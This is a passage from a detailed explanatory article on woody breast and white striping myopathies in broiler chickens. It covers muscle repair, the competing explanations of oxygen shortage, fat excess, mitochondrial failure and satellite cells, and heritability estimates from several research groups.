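2. White blood cells called granulocytes arrive within hours. Within a day, macrophages outnumber them, digest the remains and release chemical signals.
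3. The signals activate the satellite cells, which lie between the fiber's membrane and a thin sheath around it. Each satellite cell divides into two. One daughter remains a stem cell, and the other becomes a myoblast, a cell that can fuse with a muscle fiber.
4. Myoblasts gather at the damaged stretch and fuse with the fiber, which gains their nuclei.
5. The new stretch fills with contractile proteins until it looks like the rest of the fiber.

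Fibroblasts, the cells that make collagen, help repair muscle by keeping satellite cells from maturing before enough of them have formed, and by laying down a little collagen to support the tissue as it heals. After a single injury, the inflammation then subsides.

Muscle regeneration starts within a couple of days of an injury, peaks at about two weeks and fades after about a month. A fiber that dies when a bird is 14 days old would therefore still be under repair around day 44, when most broilers have already been slaughtered. Meanwhile, other fibers keep dying, and the survivors keep growing. In *In-vivo Intramuscular Collagen Synthesis, Muscle Fiber Growth and Histomorphology of Pectoralis major*, the average fiber widened from 21 micrometers at 21 days to 68 at 57 days.

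When damage continues, inflammation persists and fibroblasts keep producing collagen. Scar tissue gradually replaces the lost muscle fibers, a process called fibrosis. Fat cells often appear in the scar as well. Muscle contains cells called fibroadipogenic progenitors that can become either fat cells or collagen-producing cells, which would explain why failed repair leaves both fat and scar tissue.

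Fibrosis develops late. The Helsinki team found none in affected birds at 18 and 24 days, even where many fibers were dying, but found it frequently at 35, 38 and 42 days. Most of it must have developed between day 24 and day 35, when the team killed no birds in that experiment.

It is less clear why repair falls behind. Velleman (2015), in *Relationship of Skeletal Muscle Development and Growth to Breast Muscle Myopathies*, argues that thick fibers leave less room for connective tissue and blood supply, and that selection for large muscles has limited what satellite cells can repair. However, Ferreira and colleagues found more dividing satellite cells, macrophages and collagen in woody breast than in normal muscle, according to Velleman and Petracci (2020), in *Avian Muscle Development and Growth Mechanisms*. A simple shortage of dividing satellite cells does not fit this evidence. Either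 fibers die faster than the cells can replace them, or the cells divide but fail at a later step.

*Wooden breast myopathy is characterized by satellite cell dysfunction and syndecan-4 shedding* attributes part of the problem to the satellite cells themselves. In this study of Ross 308 broilers, affected and unaffected muscles had equal numbers of fibers with a central nucleus, a sign of recent repair in people and mice. The researchers suggest that all Ross 308 chickens may be predisposed to muscle disease. Central nuclei are weak evidence for this because pathologists consider them common in healthy poultry. The study also found occasional dead fibers and inflammation in muscles it had classed as unaffected, which is stronger evidence.

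### Why the muscle feels hard

Scar tissue is the obvious explanation for a hard fillet. Connective tissue normally takes up only 1 to 9 percent of a muscle's cross-section. It contains collagen molecules, mainly of types I and III, that line up in long fibrils. Chemical bonds called cross-links tie neighboring molecules together. The more cross-links there are, the less easily the molecules slide past each other, so the tissue yields less when pressed, the fibrils resist stretching and bending more, and cooking softens them less.

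The amount of collagen alone cannot predict hardness. Velleman notes in *Pectoralis Major (Breast) Muscle Extracellular Matrix Fibrillar Collagen Modifications* that woody breast, white striping and spaghetti meat all involve extra collagen, yet spaghetti meat is soft after cooking and woody breast is hard. In spaghetti meat, much of the added tissue is loose. Much of the difference in hardness must come from how densely the collagen fibrils are packed and how firmly cross-links join them.

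Swelling is the most likely cause of the first hardness, which appears at about three weeks. Collagen also cannot explain it, because eight of the birds that the Helsinki team killed at 18 or 24 days had markedly hard muscles without any fibrosis. Fluid had collected between the fibers where many of them were dying. Sihvo also examined nine birds at 22 days with an electron microscope and found that, in the hard areas, the compartments where fibers store calcium were two to three times their usual width. She takes this as a sign that the cells had lost control of their salt and water balance.

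Liu, Puolanne and colleagues (2020), in *Altered Sarcomeric Structure and Function in Woody Breast Myopathy*, tested whether the muscle fibers become stiff. They took breasts from eight normal and eight affected 32-day-old birds on a slaughter line and isolated fibers that still looked healthy. Fibers from affected muscles were about 20 percent wider, or roughly 44 percent larger in cross-section. They were also easier to stretch, so the surviving fibers are swollen or overgrown but not rigid. Most could extend to nearly three times their resting length, by which point most normal fibers had broken.

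However, the researchers had made the cell membranes permeable for the test, so any stiffness from water pressure inside the living fiber would have disappeared. Wide fibers and trapped fluid inside a tight sheath could make a muscle hard even though each fiber is pliable. Measuring the pressure inside hard muscles at three weeks would test this.

### The same birds from day 19 to day 55

Kawasaki, Iwasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid growth rate results in remarkably hardened breast in broilers*, followed individual birds for longer than any other researchers discussed here. They chose ten 19-day-old Ross 308 chickens with very hard breasts and ten with normal ones from a commercial Japanese farm. They selected the birds by feeling the breast and checking whether the wings could meet behind the back. They kept all twenty together until day 55, weighed them and took blood four times.

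The affected birds started out heavier than the unaffected birds, at 0.98 kg versus 0.85 kg, but after day 41 they were lighter on average. Five of them looked exhausted and gained little weight. Four affected birds died, while no unaffected birds did. If hardness were unrelated to survival, all four deaths would fall in the affected group about once in 23 times, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Two of the four also had ascites, a buildup of fluid in the belly that often accompanies heart failure in broilers. Birds that are very hard at 19 days are among the earliest and probably the worst cases, so their outcomes are weak evidence of what happens to a bird that develops a firm patch at five weeks.

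At 20 days, blood levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of injured muscle, averaged about 42,000 units per liter in affected birds and 10,000 in the others. By day 55, the average had risen to 41,000 in the birds that started out normal and fallen to 28,000 in the six surviving affected birds. Part of the rise could reflect the larger muscles of older birds. But all seven of the initially normal birds that the researchers examined under a microscope at day 55 had degenerating fibers and some fibrosis. Birds with soft breasts at three weeks are therefore unreliable as healthy controls, as Sihvo and colleagues also note about their own 18-day-old birds.

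Two affected birds regained the ability to bring their wings together, probably because the muscle between the wings had wasted away rather than recovered. Both birds were very thin, and their breast muscle fibers averaged 14 micrometers wide in one bird and 30 in the other, compared with 48 in the initially normal group.

Kawasaki and colleagues also suggest that blood enzymes can reveal damage before a bird shows outward signs. They cite a bird that had a normal breast at 19 days but a creatine kinase level as high as in the affected group. At 55 days, however, this bird could still bring its wings together and had only slight fiber damage, so its early reading did not predict a severe case. The team took muscle samples only after the birds died, so the experiment links early hardness to later health but cannot show which tissue change came first.

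### One disease or two?

Under the microscope, both white striping and woody breast show dying and regenerating fibers, immune cells, fat and scar tissue. Praud, Pampouille and colleagues (2021) report in *Refining the Diagnosis of Growth-Related Muscle Abnormalities in Chickens* that woody breast has more of nearly all of these, including fat. They argue that both defects resemble human muscular dystrophies, a group of inherited diseases in which muscle gradually breaks down. The comparison is based on how the tissue looks, and they acknowledge that the causes in chickens are still unknown.

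The Ohio State study provides the most direct evidence that white striping and woody breast are a single disease. The researchers killed 27 birds on each of three days a week from day 2 to day 46. They first saw white stripes on day 16, small hemorrhages on the surface of the muscle on day 18, deep bruising on day 21, and very pale muscle with a bulging ridge on day 23. Muscles at each later stage also had the signs of the earlier ones. The researchers concluded that white striping progresses into woody breast. They ended the experiment two weeks early because they considered it unethical to continue when most of the birds had such severe muscle damage.

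The sequence is weaker evidence than it appears. From day 16 on, every bird had some striping, so any bird with woody breast would also have stripes, whether or not one defect leads to the other. The study also defined its final stage by paleness rather than hardness, which other researchers use to define woody breast.

The Helsinki experiment did include birds without stripes:

| | No stripes | Stripes |
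|---|---|---|
| Normal firmness | 79 | 53 |
| Woody breast | 6 | 86 |

Stripes were present in 93 percent of the hard muscles and 40 percent of the others, a strong association. But six muscles were hard without stripes, which should not happen if striping is a necessary first stage. Similarly, one of Kawasaki's birds already had a hard breast at 19 days, and when it died at about 52 days, the muscle had extensive fiber damage and scarring but no visible stripes.

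The 53 striped muscles of normal firmness fit either view. Sihvo's team examined 21 of them under the microscope and found little or no fiber death and few or no lymphocytes around the veins. Such muscles could be early cases of woody breast, or cases of a milder condition that would never have hardened them. Stripes also usually ran through the whole muscle even when only one part was hard, so the two defects do not always occupy the same place.

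Researchers also disagree about whether a pathologist can tell woody breast from white striping. The review *The hypoxia-inducible factor 1 pathway plays a critical role in the development* describes fat in the connective tissue as a distinctive feature of white striping. Sihvo's team found no pattern specific to striped muscles, but it had not designed its sampling for that comparison and may have missed the stripes.

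The evidence best fits a single process of damage and repair that can leave different amounts of fat and scar tissue. This would explain why the defects look alike under the microscope and usually occur together, and why a muscle can be striped but soft, or hard but unstriped. A fixed progression from stripes to hardness has much less support. To test it, researchers would need to biopsy the same birds repeatedly and see whether those with stripes at three weeks are the ones whose breasts later harden.

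## What starts the damage?

Researchers can describe how a breast muscle becomes woody, but they still disagree about why the first fibers die. The four main explanations are that the growing muscle runs short of oxygen, that it takes up more fat and sugar than it can use, that its mitochondria fail, and that its satellite cells cannot keep up with repairs. Hoque and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the exact cause remains unclear.

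Broilers with the same genetics, raised under the same conditions to the same age, can have no woody breast, a mild case or a severe one, according to *Physiological and Pathological Mitochondrial Clearance Is Related to Pectoralis Major Muscle Pathogenesis*. All modern broilers have thick muscle fibers, so thick fibers alone cannot explain why some birds develop the condition and others don't.

### A shortage of oxygen

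Alnahhas, Pouliot and Saucier, like Velleman, argue in *The hypoxia-inducible factor 1 pathway plays a critical role in the development* (2023) that thick fibers leave too little room for capillaries. The muscle then runs short of oxygen, a state called hypoxia.

Selection for a large breast does thicken the fibers. In one experiment, researchers selected two lines of broilers for high and low breast yield. By the fifth generation, the high-yield birds had fibers 54 micrometers wide at 56 days of age, compared with 45 in the low-yield birds, and the number of fibers did not differ significantly. Three other comparisons in the same review include capillaries:

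| Comparison | Fibers | Capillaries |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers of 3.5 kg against broilers of 2.5 kg | 18% wider | 22.9% fewer |
| Fast-growing commercial line against a slow-growing line | 121% larger | 34% fewer |
| Fast-growing against slow-growing commercial broilers at market age | 48% larger in cross-section | 14.9% lower density |

Capillaries multiply, but too slowly to keep up with the growth of the muscle fibers. In the last comparison, the fibers were 1.48 times as large and a given area of muscle had 0.851 times as many capillaries. Each fiber therefore had about 26 percent more capillaries (1.48 × 0.851 = 1.26), but each capillary had about 18 percent more muscle to supply.

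Thicker muscle fibers are harder to supply with oxygen. Suppose a fiber grows from 25 to 50 micrometers across, with capillaries along its surface. Oxygen must then travel 25 micrometers to reach the center instead of 12.5. The cross-section, π × radius², grows from about 490 to 1,960 square micrometers, so each length of fiber contains four times as much muscle to supply. Its surface area only doubles, so twice as much oxygen must pass through each patch of surface.

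The oxygen level at the center falls even faster than the distance suggests. Let M be the oxygen that each unit of muscle uses, R the radius of the fiber, and K a measure of how easily oxygen moves through muscle. At a distance r from the center, the muscle inside needs M × πr² of oxygen per unit of length, which has to cross a circle with a circumference of 2πr. The oxygen pressure must therefore fall by M × r ÷ 2K per unit of distance. Adding this up from the surface to the center gives:

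drop in oxygen pressure = M × R² ÷ 4K

Doubling a muscle fiber's radius quadruples the drop in oxygen from its surface to its center. The drop also depends on how fast the fiber uses oxygen, and a resting white fiber uses little, so a thick one may still have enough at its center. Thickness measurements alone therefore cannot prove a shortage.

Cells respond to low oxygen through a protein called HIF-1, which turns on genes that help them function with less oxygen. They make one half of the protein, HIF-1α, all the time. When oxygen is plentiful, enzymes that need oxygen to work mark HIF-1α for destruction, and it lasts only minutes. When oxygen runs low, the marking stops, so HIF-1α builds up, enters the nucleus and joins the other half of the protein. The genes that HIF-1 then turns on make the cell rely less on its mitochondria and more on breaking down sugar without oxygen.

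The injury would come from two side effects. Mitochondria that work slowly leak electrons, which react with the remaining oxygen to form reactive oxygen species, unstable molecules that damage fats and proteins. Damaged membranes then let in calcium, which leads to more membrane damage and lets in still more. Affected muscle does contain more reactive oxygen species. Alnahhas and colleagues cite increases of 15 percent in woody breast and 57 percent in white striping.

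Greene, Flees and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Blue Reduces the Severity of Woody Breast Myopathy*, also measured the oxygen shortage directly by shining light into the breast muscle and analyzing blood samples. Birds with woody breast had less oxygen and hemoglobin in both muscle and blood than healthy birds. Sparse capillaries in the breast would not obviously cause low oxygen in the blood, so the heart, lungs or blood may also be involved.

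Mutryn and colleagues checked gene activity for signs of low oxygen. They compared breast muscle from 47-day-old males of a purebred, high-yielding line, five with marked woody breast and six with none. The activity of 1,637 genes differed between the groups. Six genes that HIF-1 can turn on were more active in affected muscle, including one that helps stiffen collagen. The gene for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in red muscle, was 14 times as active.

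The genes for HIF-1 itself were no more active in affected birds. This is only a minor problem, because the team measured gene activity, and cells control HIF-1α largely by destroying the protein. Later studies did find the HIF-1α gene 1.2 to about 4 times as active in affected muscle, and one of them also found more of the protein.

The gene PFKFB3, which speeds up the breakdown of sugar, was less active in affected birds, although low oxygen normally makes it more active. The six genes that did fit the low-oxygen explanation also respond to other conditions. For example, one becomes more active in regenerating muscle, and another when muscle stretches.

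The strongest evidence that a lack of oxygen can start the damage comes from an experiment that Alnahhas and colleagues describe. Researchers kept broilers in low-pressure chambers that simulated high altitude from two to six weeks of age. Woody breast developed in 90.41 percent of them, compared with 27.69 percent of birds at simulated low altitude, although both groups weighed about the same. Because the researchers lowered the oxygen themselves, muscle damage cannot have caused the initial shortage.

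*Hypoxia-induced apoptotic pathways and their contribution to fibrosis progression in wooden breast* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in male Ross 308 broilers raised for 42 days at a simulated altitude of 3,000 meters. Their median woody breast score was 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 3, compared with 0 in the controls. The low-oxygen birds were lighter (2.42 versus 2.89 kg), and their muscle fibers were about a third smaller in cross-section. If the result holds, low oxygen can damage muscle even in lighter birds with smaller fibers.

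The experiment needs to be repeated before its result can be relied on. The control birds lived in floor pens instead of chambers at normal pressure, so confinement could explain part of the difference. The mortality figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives rates of 3.1 and 7.1 percent for two groups of 48, which would mean 1.5 and 3.4 deaths. It reports a significant difference in mortality (a chi-squared value of 12.4), but so few deaths in groups this size would give a value of only about 1 or 2.

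Both experiments suggest that low oxygen can cause woody breast, but not that it does so in an ordinary barn. Thin air deprives the whole bird of oxygen, and Yan's team attributed the deaths in the low-oxygen groups to fluid in the belly and heart failure. A failing heart may have harmed the muscle too. The main weakness of this explanation is that it lacks measurements from birds in normal air before any muscle fiber has died.

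Woody breast begins with single fibers, whereas the loss of blood supply in deep pectoral myopathy kills a whole region of muscle. A milder shortage of blood might explain this difference by killing only the fibers farthest from a capillary. Researchers could test this by mapping the first fibers to die and the capillaries around them.

### An excess of fat and sugar

A muscle that lacks oxygen should break down more sugar and produce more lactic acid. But affected breasts contain less lactate than normal ones, less pyruvate (the substance from which cells make lactate) and less glycogen. Lake and Abasht see this as a problem for the oxygen explanation. In *Glucolipotoxicity* (2020), they propose a different sequence:

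1. An enzyme on the walls of blood vessels, lipoprotein lipase, splits fats in the blood, and the breast muscle takes up the fatty acids.
2. The muscle is poorly equipped to burn or store this fat, so it builds up and the cells produce reactive oxygen.
3. Reactive oxygen slows both the breakdown of sugar for energy and its storage as glycogen.
4. Glucose continues to enter the fiber. The cell turns some of it into sorbitol and into building blocks for connective tissue, and this promotes the production of collagen.

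Some researchers compare woody breast to type 2 diabetes, in which fat also builds up in muscle. In mammals, insulin causes muscle cells to move a transporter called GLUT4 to their surface, which lets glucose in. Muscle overloaded with fat responds poorly to insulin and takes up less glucose, so blood sugar rises. Researchers have caused this poor response to insulin in mice by making their muscles produce extra lipoprotein lipase. The muscles contained three times as much fat as normal, took up 52 percent less glucose in response to insulin and broke down 48 percent less of it.

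Chickens seem to lack GLUT4, which researchers could not detect in any of 19 tissues. Chicken muscle probably takes up glucose largely without insulin, so an overloaded fiber would have no way to keep glucose out. This could explain why birds with woody breast have normal blood sugar for a chicken. Lake and Abasht therefore think the affected breast resembles the heart or blood vessels of a person with diabetes more than it resembles that person's muscles. The heart and blood vessels also depend less on insulin for glucose, and diabetes can scar them.

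The best evidence for this explanation is the timing. In early biopsies, lipoprotein lipase and other fat-metabolism genes were already more active in birds that later had woody breast. Researchers also found the extra activity in the lining of inflamed veins in affected birds, where some of the earliest visible changes occur. Fat may be going to the breast instead of other tissues. Hoque and colleagues describe a comparison of ten affected and ten unaffected birds at 49 days. The affected birds had more triglyceride, the main form of stored fat, in the breast muscle and less in the liver and fat pad.

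Low oxygen could also cause the fat to build up. Alnahhas and colleagues report that when researchers exposed satellite cells from broiler breasts to low oxygen, genes for making fatty acids became more active and genes for forming muscle became less active. Healthy breast muscle makes almost no fatty acids. Fat in the muscle could therefore be an early result of low oxygen, at least where the fat comes from these cells and not from the blood.

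The muscle's uptake of glucose is the least certain step. Lake and Abasht infer it from normal blood sugar and from unpublished data on glucose transporter genes, not from measurements of glucose entering the muscle. The liver could also keep blood sugar normal by storing the glucose that the muscle doesn't take up, but this is less likely because affected birds had less glycogen in their livers than other birds.

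Lake and Abasht's objection to the oxygen explanation is also weaker than it first appears. Muscle cells can export lactate, and the protein that carries it out was 3.5 times as abundant in affected muscle. A muscle that has relied on glycogen for weeks may also have used up most of it. Their measurements of sugar breakdown came from birds about seven weeks old, so they reveal little about what happened at two weeks.

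### Failing mitochondria

Mitochondria use most of a cell's oxygen, so an oxygen shortage would affect them early. They could also fail for other reasons. In one study, broilers with a higher breast yield tended to have fewer mitochondria in the breast, but the correlation was only −0.27, which leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained.

*Mitochondrial dysfunction is a hallmark of woody breast myopathy in broiler chickens* (Greene, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared normal fillets with severely woody ones from 56-day-old Cobb 500 males. The researchers scored 512 birds but used only four to six per group for most measurements. Many mitochondria in the woody fillets were swollen or elongated, with indistinct inner folds. The woody muscle also contained more calcium and less ATP, which powers contraction and many other cell processes.

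The team suspects that calcium causes the mitochondria to fail. When calcium rises inside a fiber, the mitochondria absorb some of it. Too much opens a pore in their inner membrane, water enters, and they swell and may burst. The fiber then has less ATP for the pumps that remove calcium, so the level rises further. Mutryn's team found greater activity in two genes that help muscle cells remove calcium, as one would expect in a fiber with too much of it.

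Direct tests gave this explanation less support. Mitochondria pass electrons to oxygen through a chain of protein complexes. Complex I was somewhat less active in mitochondria from woody fillets, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081). Complexes II and IV showed no significant difference, and the enzyme that makes ATP was more active than normal. The mitochondria tested had not broken down completely, but with about six birds per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate defect. The isolation procedure may also have lost the most damaged mitochondria.

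The same researchers kept muscle cells from chick embryos in 1 percent oxygen for 24 hours. Calcium rose, and the cells consumed less oxygen and made less ATP, although their maximum capacity to use oxygen did not change significantly. This suggests that low oxygen can disturb mitochondria without destroying them. The paper says that the control cells received 95 percent oxygen, which is probably a slip for 95 percent air. If the figure is correct, the low-oxygen cells were compared with cells that had far too much oxygen.

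Damage outside the breast is the best reason to think the problem might not begin there. Shakeri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitochondrial Dysfunction Across Multiple Organs in Broilers Exhibiting Wooden Breast Myopathy*, found lower ATP and lower activity of two mitochondrial enzymes in several organs of affected birds. *Hepatic Oxidative Stress, Apoptosis, and Inflammation in Broiler Chickens* reports swollen mitochondria and more reactive oxygen species in the liver. However, the damage in other organs may have developed after the muscle began to fail. Sparse capillaries in the breast would not directly damage the liver, but weeks of muscle damage, inflammation and low oxygen in the blood could.

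The main missing evidence is a test of the mitochondria before the muscle is damaged. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the mitochondria kill the muscle fibers or fail as the fibers die.

### Satellite cells that cannot keep up

The number of healthy satellite cells could determine whether a bird with a few dead fibers recovers or develops woody breast, and so could explain some of the difference between similar birds. But a shortage of these cells would not by itself explain why a fiber dies.

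Thick fibers may make repair harder. Satellite cells, which lie on the fiber's surface, need a capillary within 21 micrometers to regenerate muscle actively, according to a study that Alnahhas and colleagues cite. Two capillaries on opposite sides of a fiber 25 micrometers wide put every point on its surface within that distance, but a fiber 50 micrometers wide needs four. Neighboring fibers can share capillaries, but a muscle whose capillaries multiply slowly will have more satellite cells out of range.

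The satellite cells themselves may have changed as well. Researchers grew satellite cells from a modern broiler line and a random-bred line, and found that PPARγ, a gene that promotes fat formation, was more active in the modern cells. When they suppressed the gene, cells from both lines accumulated less fat while multiplying. Because the cells grew in a dish, poor blood supply or dying cells nearby at the time cannot explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that satellite cells contribute to the problem instead of just responding to it, although the experiment did not test how well the cells repair muscle in a living bird.

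The effect of low oxygen on satellite cells is less clear. Mutryn and colleagues cite evidence that it makes them multiply, while the work on fatty acids suggests that low oxygen diverts them from forming muscle. Both could be true if the cells multiply but then fail to become muscle. This would also fit the large number of dividing satellite cells in woody breast.

Fibroadipogenic progenitors could then replace the dead fibers with fat and collagen. Collagen does build up in affected breasts over time. In a study that Hoque and colleagues describe, affected breasts had about twice as much insoluble collagen as unaffected ones at 35 days (12.1 versus 5.9 micrograms per milligram) and about four times as much at 57 days (27.4 versus 6.9).

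These measurements do not show which cells made the collagen or the fat. Satellite cells can accumulate fat, and in culture, muscle precursor cells from chickens activate collagen genes when oxygen is low. To find out, researchers would have to label each type of cell in a young bird and see what it becomes.

### Why damaged fillets cannot reveal the cause

Most of these studies compare woody fillets with normal ones at about slaughter age, but each proposed cause is also a likely result of muscle damage. Swelling and scar tissue increase the distance between fibers and capillaries, so less oxygen reaches the fibers. Fat cells fill the gaps that dead fibers leave. Calcium floods into dying fibers and makes their mitochondria swell, and satellite cells multiply to repair the damage. A woody fillet would probably show all of these changes no matter which came first.

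One detailed comparison found differences in 3,444 genes and 119 metabolites (small molecules that cells make or use), many of them related to mitochondria and energy. But *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) points out that studies like this began after the damage had developed, so they cannot establish whether hypoxia (low oxygen) came first. The same limitation applies to *Hypoxia-mediated programmed cell death is involved in the formation of wooden breast* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which compared affected muscle with controls to study how low oxygen might kill muscle cells.

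Gene activity is also hard to interpret because affected muscle contains more immune cells, fat cells and collagen-producing cells, and each type has its own active genes. Mutryn's team found the gene for a stress hormone 14 times as active in woody breast and suggested that immune cells might be the source. Fat-related genes may seem more active just because the sample contains more fat cells, even if the muscle fibers have not changed.

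Blood tests can detect the damage without identifying its cause. In *Identification of circulating metabolites associated with wooden breast and white striping*, Lake, Yan and colleagues (2022) analyzed blood from 246 male broilers about seven weeks old and found 98 metabolites associated with woody breast. The strongest association was with 3-methylhistidine, which muscle releases when its contractile proteins break down. Using six metabolites, they distinguished affected from unaffected birds with 94 percent accuracy, although leaving out mild cases made this easier. Such a test could help researchers follow living birds, but a high level of 3-methylhistidine would show only that muscle was breaking down.

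In one study of commercial broilers, the share of breast fibers with signs of degeneration rose from 28.1 percent at 21 days to 96.6 percent at 46 days. Other researchers found that HIF-1α gene activity increased between 21 and 42 days, which Alnahhas and colleagues take as support for the oxygen explanation. However, birds also gain weight, fat and muscle over the same weeks, so these parallel increases are weak evidence for any particular cause.

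Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one step and seeing what follows, as they did with thin air. Yan's team also tried to block a later step by giving some of the low-oxygen birds a drug that inhibits caspases, enzymes that carry out programmed cell death. The median score for woody breast fell from 2.5 to 1.5, and the share of scar tissue fell from 31.4 to 19.8 percent, while HIF-1α stayed high. This suggests that cell death comes after the oxygen shortage and before much of the scarring. But the team did not check how much of the drug reached the breast muscle, and the doubts about the rest of the experiment apply here too.

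Restricting feed is less informative because it slows growth but also changes fiber thickness, the supply of fat and sugar, and the muscle's need for oxygen. If fewer birds then develop woody breast, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Could they all be parts of one process?

The four explanations are largely compatible. Sparse capillaries could leave thick fibers short of oxygen, which would slow the mitochondria, cause reactive oxygen and calcium to build up, and kill some fibers. The same shortage could divert satellite cells from forming muscle, so that fat and collagen replace the lost fibers. Lake and Abasht accept that a poor oxygen supply may contribute to woody breast, and Greene's team treats mitochondrial failure as a consequence of hypoxia.

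Some steps may also reinforce earlier ones. When mitochondria slow down, citrate, fumarate and malate can accumulate, and affected muscle contains more of all three. These substances inhibit the enzymes that mark HIF-1α for destruction, so the cell could keep responding as if oxygen were low even after the supply improved. In a loop like this, a treatment's success at one step would not prove that the damage began there.

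The main disagreement is whether low oxygen or excess fat comes first. Oxygen has the stronger experimental support, because lowering it in living broilers greatly increased woody breast without changing their weight. The fat explanation has better evidence on timing, from birds that researchers followed individually. Mitochondrial failure and poor repair are more likely to be later stages, but the evidence does not exclude an earlier role for either. Different results in young birds would count against each explanation:

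| Proposed starting point | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Oxygen shortage | Breasts that later harden have as much oxygen as others until after fibers begin to die |
| Excess fat and sugar | Breasts that later harden take up no more fat than others before the damage begins, or blocking the extra uptake makes no difference |
| Failing mitochondria | Mitochondria work normally until after fibers begin to die |
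| Poor repair by satellite cells | After a small, deliberate injury, muscle heals equally well in birds that later develop woody breast and in those that do not |

Researchers could test several of these predictions in one flock. They would measure oxygen and take a small biopsy from one side of the breast at about one week of age. Because the biopsy injures the muscle, they would score the other side at slaughter. Most of the chicks would have to survive, and the sample would have to be large enough to include some that never develop woody breast.

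## How far are genes responsible, and are the defects tied to breast yield?

Broilers of the same breed, raised in the same barn on the same feed, can still differ in how woody their breasts become, partly because of their genes. Researchers disagree about how much genes contribute. Aviagen's geneticists attribute 2 to 10 percent of the variation in woody breast to additive genetic differences, while university researchers in the United States attribute about half of the variation to these differences.

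### How heritable are the defects?

The first estimates came from Aviagen's own records. *The genetic basis of pectoralis major myopathies in modern broiler chicken lines* (Bailey, Watson and colleagues, 2015) compared two purebred lines that the company kept in southern Scotland. The breast made up 29.4 percent of body weight in one line and 21.7 percent in the other. *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens* (Bailey, Souza and Avendano, 2020) analyzed a high-yielding line in Tennessee. All three worked for Aviagen, which treats the data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the analysis without the company's agreement. Bailey and Avendano had also worked on the 2015 paper.

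In *Genetic parameters of white striping in relation to body weight, carcass composition*, Alnahhas, Berri and colleagues (2016) studied two lines of chickens descended from a commercial fast-growing line. INRA, the French public institute for agricultural research, had selected one line for high pH in the breast meat a day after slaughter and the other for low pH. Most of the team worked at INRA, and the other co-authors came from an association of French breeders and a technical institute for the poultry sector.

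*Genetic basis and identification of candidate genes for wooden breast* (2021), by Lake, Dekkers and Abasht of the University of Delaware and Iowa State University, is the only one of the four studies that used crossbred broilers of the kind farmers raise.

| Study | Birds | Birds scored | Woody breast: grades and heritability | White striping: grades and heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, 2015 | High-yield pure line, 47 days, 2.5 kg | About 42,000 | 3 grades: 0.097 ± 0.010 | 4 grades: 0.338 ± 0.020 |
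| Bailey and colleagues, 2015 | Moderate-yield pure line, 40 days, 2.4 kg | About 56,000 | 3 grades: 0.024 ± 0.004 | 4 grades: 0.185 ± 0.012 |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2020 | High-yield pure line, about 40 days, 3.0 kg | About 38,700 | 4 grades: 0.07 ± 0.04 | 4 grades: 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Alnahhas and colleagues, 2016 | Two lines selected for meat pH, 6 weeks, 2.7 kg | 1,349 | Not scored | 3 grades: 0.65 ± 0.08 |
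| Lake and colleagues, 2021 | Cobb 500 broilers, about 7 weeks, 3.5 kg | 1,193 | 5 grades: 0.49 ± 0.06 | 4 grades: 0.50 ± 0.06 |

The figure after each ± is the standard error. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so chance alone cannot explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.49. The 2020 paper also gives the first estimate for spaghetti meat (0.04) and an estimate for deep pectoral myopathy (0.06).

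### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from the scale. Alnahhas and colleagues estimated the heritability of liability, the hidden susceptibility that produces visible stripes once it passes a threshold. Aviagen's geneticists estimated the heritability of the grades themselves. Grades discard information, because a bird just short of the threshold gets the same zero as a bird far below it. For a defect that is either present or absent, there is an approximate conversion:

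heritability of the grade = heritability of liability × z² ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of birds with the defect, and z is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. About half of the French birds had stripes, so p is 0.5 and z is 0.399. The conversion factor is then 0.159 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64, which converts 0.65 to 0.41. That is still above Aviagen's estimates for white striping, but not much above the one for the high-yield line in Scotland.

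The factor shrinks as a defect becomes rarer, which matters more for woody breast. Only 3.19 percent of birds in the high-yield Scottish line had it, which gives a factor of about 0.17. Aviagen's estimate of 0.097 would then correspond to a heritability of liability near 0.58, about as high as the estimates from France and Delaware. This number is only a rough guide. The formula assumes two grades instead of three, and for the moderate-yield line, where 0.16 percent of birds had woody breast, it gives an impossible heritability of 1.4. But the correction clearly raises the estimate, so a low heritability for a rare defect may mostly reflect its rarity.

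The Delaware team's scale was also unusually sensitive. A bird with a hard patch covering 1 percent of its breast scored above zero, and 79 percent of the birds did. Because the birds were spread over five grades, the scores captured much more of the variation between them. Lake and colleagues cite the low rates of the defects in Aviagen's lines, and note that heritability is specific to a population and its environment. Their broilers were crosses, a week or more older than most of Aviagen's birds and up to a kilogram heavier.

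Aviagen's geneticists raise another objection to the French estimate. Chicks with the same mother resemble each other partly because of her eggs, and an analysis that ignores this can overstate the influence of the chicks' genes. Alnahhas and colleagues allowed for the mother's effect only in their analysis of body weight. The objection is fair, but the error is probably too small to turn a low estimate for white striping into a high one. In the 2020 data, leaving out the mother's effect would have raised the heritability of deep pectoral myopathy from 0.06 to 0.09 and that of spaghetti meat from 0.04 to 0.074.

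Some or all of these differences in method could remain even if no researcher had a stake in the results, so the gap isn't evidence that Aviagen's figures are biased. Aviagen's samples are also about 30 times as large as the others. The company's interest is more evident in the conclusions it draws from the figures.

In a later study of blood markers, Lake and colleagues estimated an even higher heritability, 0.90 ± 0.18, for 3-methylhistidine, the muscle breakdown product most closely associated with both defects. Their sample left out mild cases, which tends to exaggerate differences between families, but the result suggests that genes strongly affect how much muscle a bird breaks down.

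### Do the same genes affect the defects and breast yield?

Genetic correlations address this question. They also vary less with the grading scale than heritability does, so they are easier to compare across studies.

| Study | Woody breast and breast yield | White striping and breast yield | Woody breast and body weight | White striping and body weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, 2015, high-yield line | 0.002 ± 0.064 | 0.033 ± 0.008 | −0.027 ± 0.055 | 0.076 ± 0.038 |
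| Bailey and colleagues, 2015, moderate-yield line | 0.141 ± 0.072 | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.160 ± 0.072 | 0.228 ± 0.037 |
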